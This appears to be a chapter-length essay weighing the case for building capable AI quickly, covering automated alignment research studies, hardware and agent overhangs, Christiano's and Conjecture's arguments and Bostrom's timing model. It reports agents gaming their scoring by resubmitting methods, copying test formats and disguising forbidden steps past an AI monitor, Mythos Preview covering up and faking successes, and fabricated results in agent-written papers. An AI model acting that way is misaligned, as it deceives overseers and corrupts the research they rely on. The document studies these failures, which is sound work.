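Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's cover-ups by building the model and using it. Supporters of rapid development argue from cases like this that researchers need capable systems to study, partly because a method that fixes a weak model may not fix a strong one. They also expect these systems to do some of the research, faster and more cheaply than people.

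Alignment researchers could need highly capable systems to study without needing them to help do the research, or the reverse. A cancer researcher, for example, needs live tumour cells but doesn't expect the cells to design the treatment. Neither claim establishes how soon researchers need such systems, so the case for building them quickly requires a further argument.

### Learning by building

In a 2010 blog post, Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), argued that a solid theory of AGI safety would have to come partly from experiments on early systems. He was answering Yudkowsky's institute, which feared that anyone who built an AGI without such a theory would probably cause a disaster.

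OpenAI later made a similar idea its policy, under the name iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable models and expects to learn from how people use and misuse each one. Anthropic has defended building frontier models partly by arguing that some safety problems, and some methods for solving them, appear only in large models. Both companies sell these models, so they have a commercial reason to believe the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

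OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan relied on AI systems to do alignment research. The textbook chapter *ASI Safety* describes the plan's three steps. Developers first train an assistant on human feedback, then train AI systems to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided, and finally train systems that do alignment research while people review the results. OpenAI believed that building such a researcher would be easier than solving the whole alignment problem. The chapter calls the approach a "meta plan" because it leaves the AI to work out the actual plan for aligning superintelligence.

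Google DeepMind's 2025 technical approach to AI safety assumes that capability will not jump sharply without a large increase in computing power or research effort. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct the methods before building the next. Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean using AI labour to improve civilisation's capacity to handle the alignment problem. He considers automated alignment research an especially important part of this.

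### Anthropic's automated researchers

Until recently, people could only guess how well this would work. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher represents people, and the strong student represents an AI that knows more than they do. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that the training recovers:

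Gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) / (student's best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could get 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after another five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

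A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
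- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, then chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent started again.

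The score for each safety test is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covers:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test has closed 75% of its gap to a score of 1. For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five tests, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so neglecting one test lowers the overall score sharply. A method that fails to improve even one test score gets zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

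According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor called Petri. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them on the same tests. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

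Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw any results and so couldn't revise their ideas. This is a serious handicap under the scoring rule, which gives zero to a method that works very well on two tests but does nothing on the third. A researcher who saw those scores might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

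The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better with more time, resources and incentive.

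According to Anthropic's summary, agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals, though, and the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues think their study supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The agents' methods depended heavily on human work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used a variant of one published technique. Without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4%, although this comparison rests on single runs. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but they had all already read the human literature.

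Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to the superalignment plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Sonnet was improving the same Petri score the researchers used to judge it, and the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index. Aligning a far more capable successor could be much harder.

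### Research without a score to improve

No outside group appears to have published a replication of the August study, though its code is public. The closest independent check uses the same model on a different kind of work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

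They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with hypotheses similar to the human authors'. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

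Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Still, one of the questions was about controlling the personas of language models, which is close to alignment. The August study used the same model, which makes the contrast informative. The model did well when a program gave it feedback on its progress within the hour, and badly when it had to decide for itself what counted as progress.

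Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, also found that automated researchers often fail to make the key decisions that human researchers made in a comparable situation. The study measured how closely the agents' decisions matched the human ones, so some may have been different but no worse.

*ScientistTwo* (2026) reports the opposite about its own system. Two automated reviewers scored the system's papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was also the most lenient reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, where it recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had agents write 117 papers,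 and the best agent's work matched the average human conference submission when a reviewer read only the manuscript. Scores fell sharply when reviewers could also inspect the code and data, and manual checks found fabricated results and experiments too small to support their conclusions.

How much automation can speed up alignment research therefore depends on how much of the work can be scored reliably. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which matter. He thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judgment there within 18 months. Africa also graded one of the rejected papers, so his view isn't fully independent of that result. But Anthropic says something similar about its April study, which used a problem unusually well suited to automation.

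### Checking work by systems nobody trusts yet

Better agents may overcome these weaknesses and still produce research that people can't rely on. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that this plan could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

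They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. An example is deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a much more capable model in real use. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file in a way that lets the tested model know it is being tested for scheming.

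Combining many results can also create false confidence if the results aren't independent. Suppose people start with even odds that a new agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same evidence in different forms, they count as one paper, so the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is 33%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a large volume of papers makes those assumptions harder to find.

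Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same faults, but they expect the faults to be worse in automated research. They see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't. Developers could also break hard judgments into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate. Nobody has yet shown that either remedy works for judging whether a new model is safe.

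Chen and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by choosing failures that tests can measure, but their study still needed protection against cheating. Their monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, none of which became a reported result. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer.

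The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the work and served as the monitor. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it says future models may not. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

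### A toy model of speed

Suppose that, despite these problems, access to capable systems does help alignment research. A simple model with invented numbers can show whether this favours building them quickly.

Alignment requires 100 units of work before AI reaches a dangerous level of capability. On a ten-year path, 60 units come from time, at 6 a year, as people develop ideas, wait for results and train students. The other 40 come from access to better systems along the way:

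Work done = 6 × years + 40

If developers reach the same level in five years, researchers complete 30 + 40 = 70 units and are 30 short. The model can be changed to favour access or to make its benefits depend on time:

| Where the work comes from | Ten years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units from time, 40 from access | 100 | 70 |
| All 100 units from access | 100 | 100 |
| 60 units from time, 40 from access at 4 a year | 100 | 50 |

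Even if alignment progress depends entirely on access to more capable systems, building them faster makes no difference, because a slower path passes through the same systems. It may be most realistic to assume that researchers need months to learn from each new model, in which case they have half as long with each one if the next arrives twice as soon.

Automated research seems to rescue the case for speed, because agents could do years of work in months. Suppose people work alone for the first eight years at 6 units a year, and then have agents that raise the rate to 26 a year for the last two:

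8 × 6 + 2 × 26 = 48 + 52 = 100

If everything happens twice as fast, people have four years alone and one with the agents:

4 × 6 + 1 × 26 = 24 + 26 = 50

Making the agents more productive doesn't change this. Halving the time at every level of capability halves the work done there, whatever the rate.

But now suppose developers hurry through the first stage and then stay for four years at the level where agents are useful and not yet dangerous:

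4 × 6 + 4 × 26 = 24 + 104 = 128

This path takes eight years instead of ten and gets more work done. This is the best version of the argument for capable researchers, but it supports reaching a useful level soon only if developers can recognise that level and stop there, so it doesn't support developers who plan to keep going at full speed.

A supporter of speed throughout has to add some benefit that comes from speed itself. For example, rapid progress might alarm governments and draw more people into alignment research. In the original model, this would have to double the yearly rate from 6 units to 12 just to break even. Delay might also create an overhang or let a less careful rival get ahead. If research on early systems is mostly wasted because later ones turn out to be so different, the rate would be lower than 6 units a year, which would make speed less harmful but wouldn't make it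 beneficial.

The model adds the work that comes from time to the work that comes from access. If time and access multiply each other instead, as they might when agents build on research by humans, halving the time halves all the work, and the shortfall grows from 30 units to 50.

### Work that takes time in sequence

More agents can run more experiments at once, but they can't use the result of an experiment that hasn't finished. In the August study, five agents shared about 150 attempts, or around 30 rounds each. With half an hour of training per round, 30 rounds take 15 hours, plus time for planning and scoring. If each experiment took three days, they would take 90 days.

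Chen and colleagues expect slow feedback to become a real problem for alignment research. Some of the more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see a rare failure at all. They worry that alignment will keep improving but more slowly than capability research, which usually gets quicker feedback.

They suggest training a forecaster to predict which experiments are worth running, and looking for short tests that predict the results of long ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report of the April study, that a shortage of people also holds back alignment research, because the field has many more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents can relieve that shortage immediately. This would shorten the work that people can do in parallel, so work that has to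 happen in order would make up a larger share of what remains.

### Failures that nobody can repair

Learning by building works well when mistakes are survivable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the error, which had done little harm. But a wrong conclusion about a superintelligent agent could lead people to deploy it, and they might not get a chance to revise the conclusion.

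Supporters of iterative deployment can reply that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the safety methods that worked before will probably still work, and failures will first appear while they are small enough to contain. This is a reasonable hope for many failures. It is weakest for an agent that behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at misbehaving, since earlier models would show no sign of the problem.

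Small steps also mean many handovers. If each generation of agents certifies the next, and each certification has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Larger steps would reduce the number of handovers but make each one harder to judge. A developer can improve the odds by spending longer on each certification, but rapid development leaves less time for that.

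### How much existing models can still teach

The August study is some evidence that weak models are worth studying. Capable AI agents did the research, but the models they trained had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the methods still worked on larger models. The April study gives some reason to doubt this. Its best method recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 47% on new coding tasks, but produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic cautions that it tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method. It also thinks agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

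So researchers do need to test a method on strong models before relying on it. But Sonnet 4 already existed and was far from the most capable model available at the time. Researchers could still learn much of what they would from stronger models by testing ones that developers have already built.

After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe, and that it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets. It also found that biased reasoning was less common in its newer models, and suspects that changes to its training were responsible.

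Iterative deployment worked more or less as intended here, since the company learned something from real use that its tests had missed. It also left a backlog of questions about existing models, starting with why the incidents happened. Developers can use their current agents to work on the questions that have reliable tests, for about $4 an hour, without first training a more capable model.

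## Whether building agents early avoids a larger jump later

While developers pause to study their present models, chip makers keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so the next large model anyone trains might be far more capable than today's best. Some supporters of rapid development conclude that it is safer to build each more capable model as soon as it becomes possible.

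They call the stored-up potential an overhang, and it comes in several forms. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), a post by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes the hardware form. If governments banned all progress in AI capability for five years and then lifted the ban completely, chips would have improved in the meantime, so the first new training run could be far larger than the last one before the ban. Chips also limit how many copies of a finished model can run at once. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog points out that "overhang" has also meant the possibility that a single training run could take the world from having no systems with a given ability to having a great many.

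An algorithmic overhang is a set of methods that would work but that few people know or use. For example, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, improved existing models without new chips.

An agent overhang arises when strong models exist before anyone has turned them into agents. *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (2024) describes a version in which language models learn to plan and forecast while pursuing no goals of their own. The first goal-seeking agents could consult these models, so they would skip the stage when they are clumsy and easy to stop. The post suggests developing agents faster and the models that plan for them more slowly.

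The argument for building early has three premises:

1. Unused potential keeps growing during a delay.
2. Somebody will eventually use it, and quickly.
3. A sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual rise to the same level.

The third premise is plausible, since a jump gives researchers less time with each level of capability and everyone else less time to adapt. The second premise depends on how the delay ends. If governments never lift a limit, or raise it gradually, nobody can use the whole overhang at once.

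### How large the jump could be

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* (2026). When sales grow steadily, the total computing power in use grows at the same rate. Epoch AI adds that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of that total.

Suppose every developer halts large training runs for two years, and the first one to resume uses the same share of the world's chips as before, for the same number of months. The size of its run compared with today's largest depends on what chip makers did during the halt:

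Production keeps growing: 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times

Production continues at today's rate: (1.09 + 2) / 1.09 = 2.8 times

Production stops: 1 time

The 1.09 in the second line is the number of years it would take to make all existing chips at today's production rate, which follows from the growth rate (1 / ln 2.5). The third line assumes no chips wear out.

A training run 6.25 times larger is a big step, but smaller than developers would ordinarily take in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 25-fold over two years. To match that 25-fold increase after a halt, a developer would have to use four times its former share of the chips or train for longer.

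The developer would also need a data centre to put them in. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would be about 11 times larger after two years if building continued throughout the halt. If building stopped, the developer would face a long wait. Epoch AI puts the lead time for Meta's Hyperion site, for example, at four to five years.

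Some estimates are much larger. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, drew a reply that put the jump after a three-year pause at about 32,000 times. The reader assumed three new generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, then an equal gain from better algorithms, and a doubling of spending each year:

4³ × 64 × 2³ = 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768

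Three chip generations in three years is too many, since Nvidia has released one about every two years. But the reply correctly includes algorithms, which the chip calculation leaves out. A limit on the largest training runs would not stop people from making smaller models more efficient, and their methods might also work on larger ones.

### A steeper rise that doesn't come sooner

The figure of 32,000 is the increase from before the pause to after it. Without a pause, the same chips, algorithms and spending would have produced the same increase over the same three years, but in smaller steps.

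Suppose AI becomes dangerous when somebody trains a model with 625 times the computing power of today's largest run. That takes four years if the computing power of the largest run grows fivefold each year. The table compares this with a two-year halt, after which growth resumes at the same rate.

| Scenario | First run after the halt | Dangerous level reached | Time from the end of the halt to the dangerous level |
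|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | – | Year 4 | 4 years (from today) |
| Halt, chip production stops | 1 time today's | Year 6 | 4 years |
| Halt, production stays at today's rate | 2.8 times | Year 5.4 | 3.4 years |
| Halt, production keeps growing | 6.25 times | Year 4.9 | 2.9 years |
| Halt, and the developer catches up completely | 25 times | Year 4 | 2 years |

The dangerous level never arrives before year 4, since the overhang can at most cancel the delay. But the overhang does shorten the time it takes to get from today's level to the dangerous one, so researchers get two extra years with today's models and less time with the models in between.

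Whether that is a good trade depends on how much researchers learn in each kind of year. Suppose they learn twice as much in a year with steadily improving models as in a year with today's. With no halt, they get 4 × 2 = 8 units of learning. With a halt during which chip production keeps growing, they get 2 + 2 × 2.9 = 7.8, which is slightly less. If production stays at today's rate during the halt, they get 8.8, and if it stops, they get 10. If progress catches up completely after the halt, they get only 6. On these assumptions, the overhang argument counts against a halt that covers only training, but not against one that also covers chips.

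A halt could cause AI to reach the dangerous level sooner if scarcity led researchers to efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. Developers with plenty of chips may not look very hard for ways to use fewer. But they already have a strong reason to look, since any saving lets them train a better model for the same money. They also probably would not catch up completely after a halt, because they learn from each large training run how to do the next, and they would have skipped several.

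*Against "argument from overhang risk"* adds that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, including chips, research and new staff. These can't all recover at once, so using up the overhang would take time. If the last stages would have taken two years with gradual progress and take eighteen months in the rush after a pause, researchers lose only six months of the period they most wanted.

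Readers who replied to the essay argue that demand for chips would hardly fall, because companies would still buy them to run existing models and gamers would still buy graphics cards. One reader agrees with the essay about a thorough pause on AI research, but thinks governments could realistically only limit the largest training runs, which would leave most of the overhang in place. Epoch AI's figures support this reader. It estimates that the capacity of chips to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general, so much of the industry's growth doesn't depend on training.

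### Overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which an outside event paused a technology while its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up growth followed. It searched 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, several hundred graphs in total.

The closest match was the land speed record. It made no significant progress from 1939, when the war diverted industry, until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again just short of the earlier trend. Few people spent much money on the record, so engineers working on a more important technology might have adopted the jet engine sooner.

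Optical cables stopped improving for a while and then caught up completely, but the pause had a technical cause: the next generation needed three design changes at once. Alcohol in the United States is a better test of a ban. Production methods improved in general during Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, yet Americans drank less afterwards than they had before. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of producing alcohol.

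Nuclear plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. If costs would return to the earlier trend once the rules were repealed, repeal should make plants about a million times cheaper. Supporters of nuclear power predict that it would make them ten times cheaper.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. A ban can also deter investors, and it reduces demand for the banned technology's inputs. AI accounts for much of the market for advanced chips, whereas fast cars account for almost none of the market for jet engines.

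A reply on AI Impacts' blog argues that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the land speed record is a better guide to AI than the hundreds of graphs that show no overhang. The search also found very few technologies that an outside event had paused, so the lack of catch-up growth is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests. Warships might be another example of an overhang. The United States built few under the naval treaties between the world wars and a great many once war came, but wartime spending explains most of that growth. AI Impacts still considers a hardware overhang plausible, and rejects only the view that it is the most likely result of a pause.

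### Christiano's case for early agents

An agent overhang could disappear much faster than a hardware overhang, because turning a language model into an agent doesn't require building a chip factory. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, discussed this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), where he defended publishing test results for agents. Critics feared that the results would help people build better agents. He answered that speeding up the development of such agents was neutral for safety, or perhaps good.

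Christiano's first reason was that agents of the time, such as AutoGPT, worked through steps people could read. They repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step and carried it out. A person would probably approve of each step, because the model was predicting what people would do. If agents improve, developers can also reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker underlying model. Christiano thinks this makes hidden goals less likely, because he expects that risk to rise with the complexity of whatever developers train as a single unit.

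The second reason was that underinvesting in agents could create an overhang. Companies were investing billions in larger models, and if they invested only millions in agents, they would create what Christiano called "dry tinder", meaning that a little money could later set off very fast progress. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements.

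Let c be the number of days returned for each day of acceleration, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now:

Net value of one day's acceleration = c × v − 1

Christiano guessed that c is about 0.5. He also thought that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once systems are very powerful, so v is 2 and the net value is zero. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for c. The net value is +0.8 days if c is 0.9 and −0.6 days if c is 0.2. He expected time for policy to gain value even faster, which favours acceleration.

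The same reasoning limits the argument. Christiano notes that c must average zero across everything that drives progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings every later stage a day closer. Some kinds of investment return time only because others don't. Capability-first development is meant to speed up chips, models and agents together, so there is no reason to expect it to return any time.

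Christiano said he would strongly discourage anyone from accelerating agents as a safety strategy. He thought that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, the priority would be to notice this, slow the development of larger models, and do the work with the existing ones, which are relatively safe. An agent overhang can therefore be a reason to stop training new models.

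### Language agents as a safer design

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) developed the first of these reasons in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language agent, in their sense, is a program built around a language model. It stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files in ordinary language, and sends the relevant parts to the model whenever it needs a decision. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for votes.

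They argue that this design eases three problems.

- Developers often reward the wrong thing. One team wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can simply receive the instruction to put the red bricks on top.
- Agents can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. Some agents that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys they had no use for. A language agent can work out that a spare key opens nothing.
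- People can't read a neural network's reasons. They can read a language agent's plan in its files and stop it if the plan is dangerous.

To estimate the effect, they start from Carlsmith's figures for the risk of losing control of human-level AI. They think the new design reduces two of his four probabilities "very substantially" and one "moderately". They then try two interpretations of those words.

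| Step toward catastrophe | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| The power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

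The multiplication is correct, but the reductions are judgments about a design that was then a few months old. They also all assume that the plan in the files is the agent's real plan. If there is a 50% chance that this is false, and the risk then returns to 10%, the average risk is about 5%, even if the large reductions hold otherwise.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say it may be safer not to build agents at all, and they recommend language agents only to people who will build some kind of agent anyway. They do not argue for building them quickly. They suggest improving an agent's memory and tools while leaving the model inside it mostly unchanged. They also anticipated that companies would have a reason to invest in agents trained with reinforcement learning instead if those performed better.

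### Whether people can still read the steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its attempts. In a comment on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, predicted that developers would use it to train whole agents on complicated tasks. He expected these agents to be hard to inspect, and their written reasoning to become a less faithful record of how they reached their answers. Christiano expected such training to make little difference to performance, and predicted that even these agents would reason in steps people could follow, at least on the surface.

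Habryka was right about the training, since the leading agents of 2025 and 2026 were trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and this training made far more than a marginal difference. Christiano has so far been mostly right that agents would keep reasoning in ordinary words. For instance, the agents in Anthropic's August study still tended to write down their plans to cheat.

But a model's readable reasoning can be incomplete, as it sometimes was with Mythos Preview and reportedly was with Astra. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought a model would struggle to secretly steer an agent because nobody would tell it that its answers controlled one. Developers now train models to act as agents, so the models almost certainly have that information.

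Another of Christiano's reasons for optimism has held up badly. He thought language agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, because nobody had to give them a measurable goal. But reinforcement on results does give them one, and early versions of Mythos Preview were already faking successes while agents still failed at much of the work people do.

Christiano distinguished training that rewards outcomes from training that rewards each action according to a supervisor's judgment of it, whatever happens next. A hospital could train its agent by having pharmacists rate each proposed order, or by counting the shortages left in the database. Only the count would reward the agent for altering the records. Christiano thought training on supervisors' judgments was about as safe as training a model to imitate people. After Habryka's comment, he revised his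 post to make clear that he meant improvements in how developers assemble agents from models, not in how they train agents as a whole.

The safety argument therefore supports a narrower policy than building capable agents quickly. It favours building agents by improving the tools, memory and division of work around models whose reasoning people can check. A commenter on the essay against the overhang argument suggests that a pause on new training runs might even help, because developers who couldn't train larger models would put more effort into such agents.

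### Conjecture's rebuttal

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the alignment company Conjecture, disputes the overhang argument. It predates Christiano's post on agents by several months and responds to his earlier writing about training models on human feedback, but most of its points also apply to agents.

Conjecture argues that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering a new capability. Chain-of-thought prompting took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text game. Once it was widely known, laboratories began training models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture thinks the slow spread delayed AI progress and that the delay was good. It adds that no theory tells developers which capabilities are safe in which models, so each improvement is a gamble.

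In his later post, Christiano gives a different history, in which people discovered chain-of-thought reasoning independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He thinks it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. Both accounts can be true, since publicity may still determine when the large laboratories act on an idea that several people found early.

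Conjecture also warns that small gains made early have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential. The gap in capability does grow, but the gain in time doesn't. Suppose somebody's work makes training 10% more effective, in a field where training grows fivefold a year:

Days gained = 365 × ln(1.1) / ln(5) = 22

The field reaches every later level 22 days sooner. For this lead to grow, early success would have to raise the growth rate, for example by attracting investors. Christiano mentions this objection without naming Conjecture. He thinks early investment mostly makes later growth harder and that the previous ten years of AI supported this view, though he doesn't consider the question simple.

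Conjecture argues more convincingly that small accelerations add up when many people reason this way. If fifty research groups each decide that 22 days hardly matter, together they bring the dangerous level forward by about three years. Conjecture adds that any one group can accelerate AI without the others' consent, and that those who do gain money and prestige. It concludes that the case for accelerating should be overwhelming. Christiano's estimate doesn't meet that standard, because the benefits and harms are equal at his central guesses. He would reply that withholding information about what AI can do is also risky, because developers and governments that underestimate their systems take too few precautions. That is a good reason to publish test results, which developers can do without building a more capable agent.

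The dry tinder argument is also weaker now than it was in 2023. Christiano expected acceleration to give back time later in neglected areas and to lose extra time in areas that already receive heavy investment. Agents were arguably neglected in 2023, but by late 2026 the leading companies were using them heavily and competing to improve them. If a day of acceleration now gives back no time, its net value in his formula is −1.

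Easy improvements surely remain in some fields. For example, a hospital pharmacy that has never used an agent could connect an existing model to its stock list and have pharmacists check the results. Doing this early would spread out changes that might otherwise come in a rush, and it wouldn't require a new model.

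## What delay costs and how much risk that justifies

A pause would do harm even if no sudden jump in AI capabilities followed it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might cure, and the risks of engineered pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers would remain during the pause. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe and how many people die in the meantime.

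*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to weigh the harm from delay against the risk of building superintelligence. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she probably has only months to live. She could wait for a more skilful surgeon, though she might die before one arrives. Bostrom prefers this analogy to the common one of Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

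### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence immediately or never. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The 40 is roughly the number of years an average person has left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. The 1,400 is the number of years an average person would live if a successful superintelligence developed medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy young adults in rich countries die each year, and at that constant risk a person would live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

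The general version includes quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives without improving their quality, the limit falls to 33%.

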